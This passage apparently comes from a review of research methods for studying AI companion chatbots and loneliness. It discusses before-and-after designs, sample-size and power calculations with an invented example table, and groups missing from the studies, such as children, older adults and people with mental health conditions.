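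Mitchell and colleagues concede that software can only roughly estimate a person's state of mind from text, and that a user who never mentions distress may still feel it. Companies also own most of the conversations that such research would need. Researchers use terms for study designs loosely as well. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, call a 12-week study of Replika users a randomised controlled trial, but Guingrich and Graziano describe the same study as surveys and interviews with people who already used the app, and mention no assignment to groups.

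### How a before-and-after study can miss a change

Pi and Hunter's criticism of before-and-after studies matters because people's reactions may not change steadily in one direction. The table gives invented average loneliness scores for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 60.

| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 30 | 34 | 38 | 35 | 30 |
| Word games | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

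A study that measured loneliness only at the start and after week 4 would find no change in either group. But the companion's users averaged 34.25 across the four weeks, over four points more than the players, and were eight points lonelier in week 2. A study that ended after two weeks would report substantial harm. A study that first measured loneliness after week 1, when the ChatGPT trial first measured emotional dependence, would report a fall from 34 to 30.

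Something similar may have happened in the Replika trial, where the chatbot group's stronger wish for company appeared only in the two middle surveys. That difference could also be due to chance, so researchers who add surveys should decide in advance which comparison matters most.

Weekly averages can still hide changes in individuals. If some people are loneliest in week 1 and others in week 3, the group's average may barely move. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least three surveys, short questions during daily life or automatic records of use. Their two surveys were a year apart on average, with a standard deviation of almost three months. They could not tell whether Character.AI had changed its chatbots in between. More frequent measurements would make it easier to see whether users' feelings shifted after an update.

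### How many people a small effect requires

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the approximate number of people needed is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For a difference of 0.1, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. If researchers expect half to drop out, they have to recruit about 3,140 per group, or nearly 6,300 in total.

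No trial in the table of cases has close to the required number of participants. Solving the sample-size formula for the difference gives the smallest one that a simple comparison could detect with 80% power.

| Comparison | People per group | Smallest difference (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Blossom and text chatbot | 14 and 12 | 1.1 |
| Relational and reserved Laura | 33 and 27 | 0.73 |
| Two avatar groups after two months | About 48 | 0.58 |
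| Replika and word games | About 78 | 0.45 |
| ChatGPT text and one voice | About 327 | 0.22 |
| Friendly and cold chatbots | About 740 | 0.15 |

The smaller trials could therefore disagree by chance alone. If the true effect is 0.2, most studies the size of the Replika study will find no significant effect, and the few that do will overestimate its size.

These figures are too pessimistic for some outcomes. When researchers adjust for people's starting scores, they need only 1 − r² times as many people, where r is the correlation between starting and final scores. With a correlation of 0.8, 1,568 people per group becomes about 565. Loneliness scores are about that stable. In the ChatGPT trial, people who started one point lonelier ended 0.88 points lonelier on average, so the trial could probably have detected a difference in loneliness of little more than 0.1.

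Adjustment does not help with attachment, because nobody can rate their attachment to an agent they have not met. Researchers can ask beforehand about related traits, such as how easily someone becomes attached to people, but those traits predict the final score less well. Researchers would therefore still need nearly the full 1,570 people per group to detect a small effect of a face or voice on attachment.

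Recruiting twice as many people makes up for the lost numbers when half drop out, but not for differences between those who leave and those who stay.

### Who is missing from the studies

Pi and Hunter warn that children, older adults and people with mental health conditions may face distinct risks from long-term companionship with AI. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, but the large trials recruited adults. Studies of children with robots are only a partial substitute. In *Robots as social companions?* (2025), Sharan, Peter and colleagues studied children's sense of companionship and social presence with a robot over time. They call for more research on whether the predictions of a successor to the computers-are-social-actors theory hold over time.

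Many studies of health advisers have included older adults. As early as the 2000s, *Acceptance and Usability of a Relational Agent Interface by Urban Older Adults*, by Bickmore, Caruso and Clough-Gorr, tested an animated exercise adviser that older city residents, mostly from minority groups, used at home every day for two months. Such advisers followed scripts and talked mainly about health, so the results may not apply to an isolated widower who spends every evening with a companion that can talk about anything.

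Evidence on people with mental health conditions comes mostly from small subgroups. The Replika trial, for example, compared 31 vulnerable users with 47 others, and could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. In one exploratory analysis of its data, people with more mental health problems attributed more human qualities to the chatbot, but a more cautious analysis did not confirm this.

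Even a trial large enough to detect an average effect may be too small to show who is most affected. To find out whether a chatbot affects lonely people 0.1 standard deviations more than others, researchers need about four times as many people as they would to detect an average effect of the same size. If half the participants are lonely, that is about 12,500 people, roughly as many as in the French trial.

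For people at high risk, random assignment may also be unethical. Mitchell and colleagues suggest simulating users with language models to study dangerous conversations without exposing anyone to them. But they warn that simulated people can reproduce stereotypes, become unrealistic over long periods and fail to reveal risks absent from the model's training data. Simulations are therefore least reliable for groups that researchers know little about.
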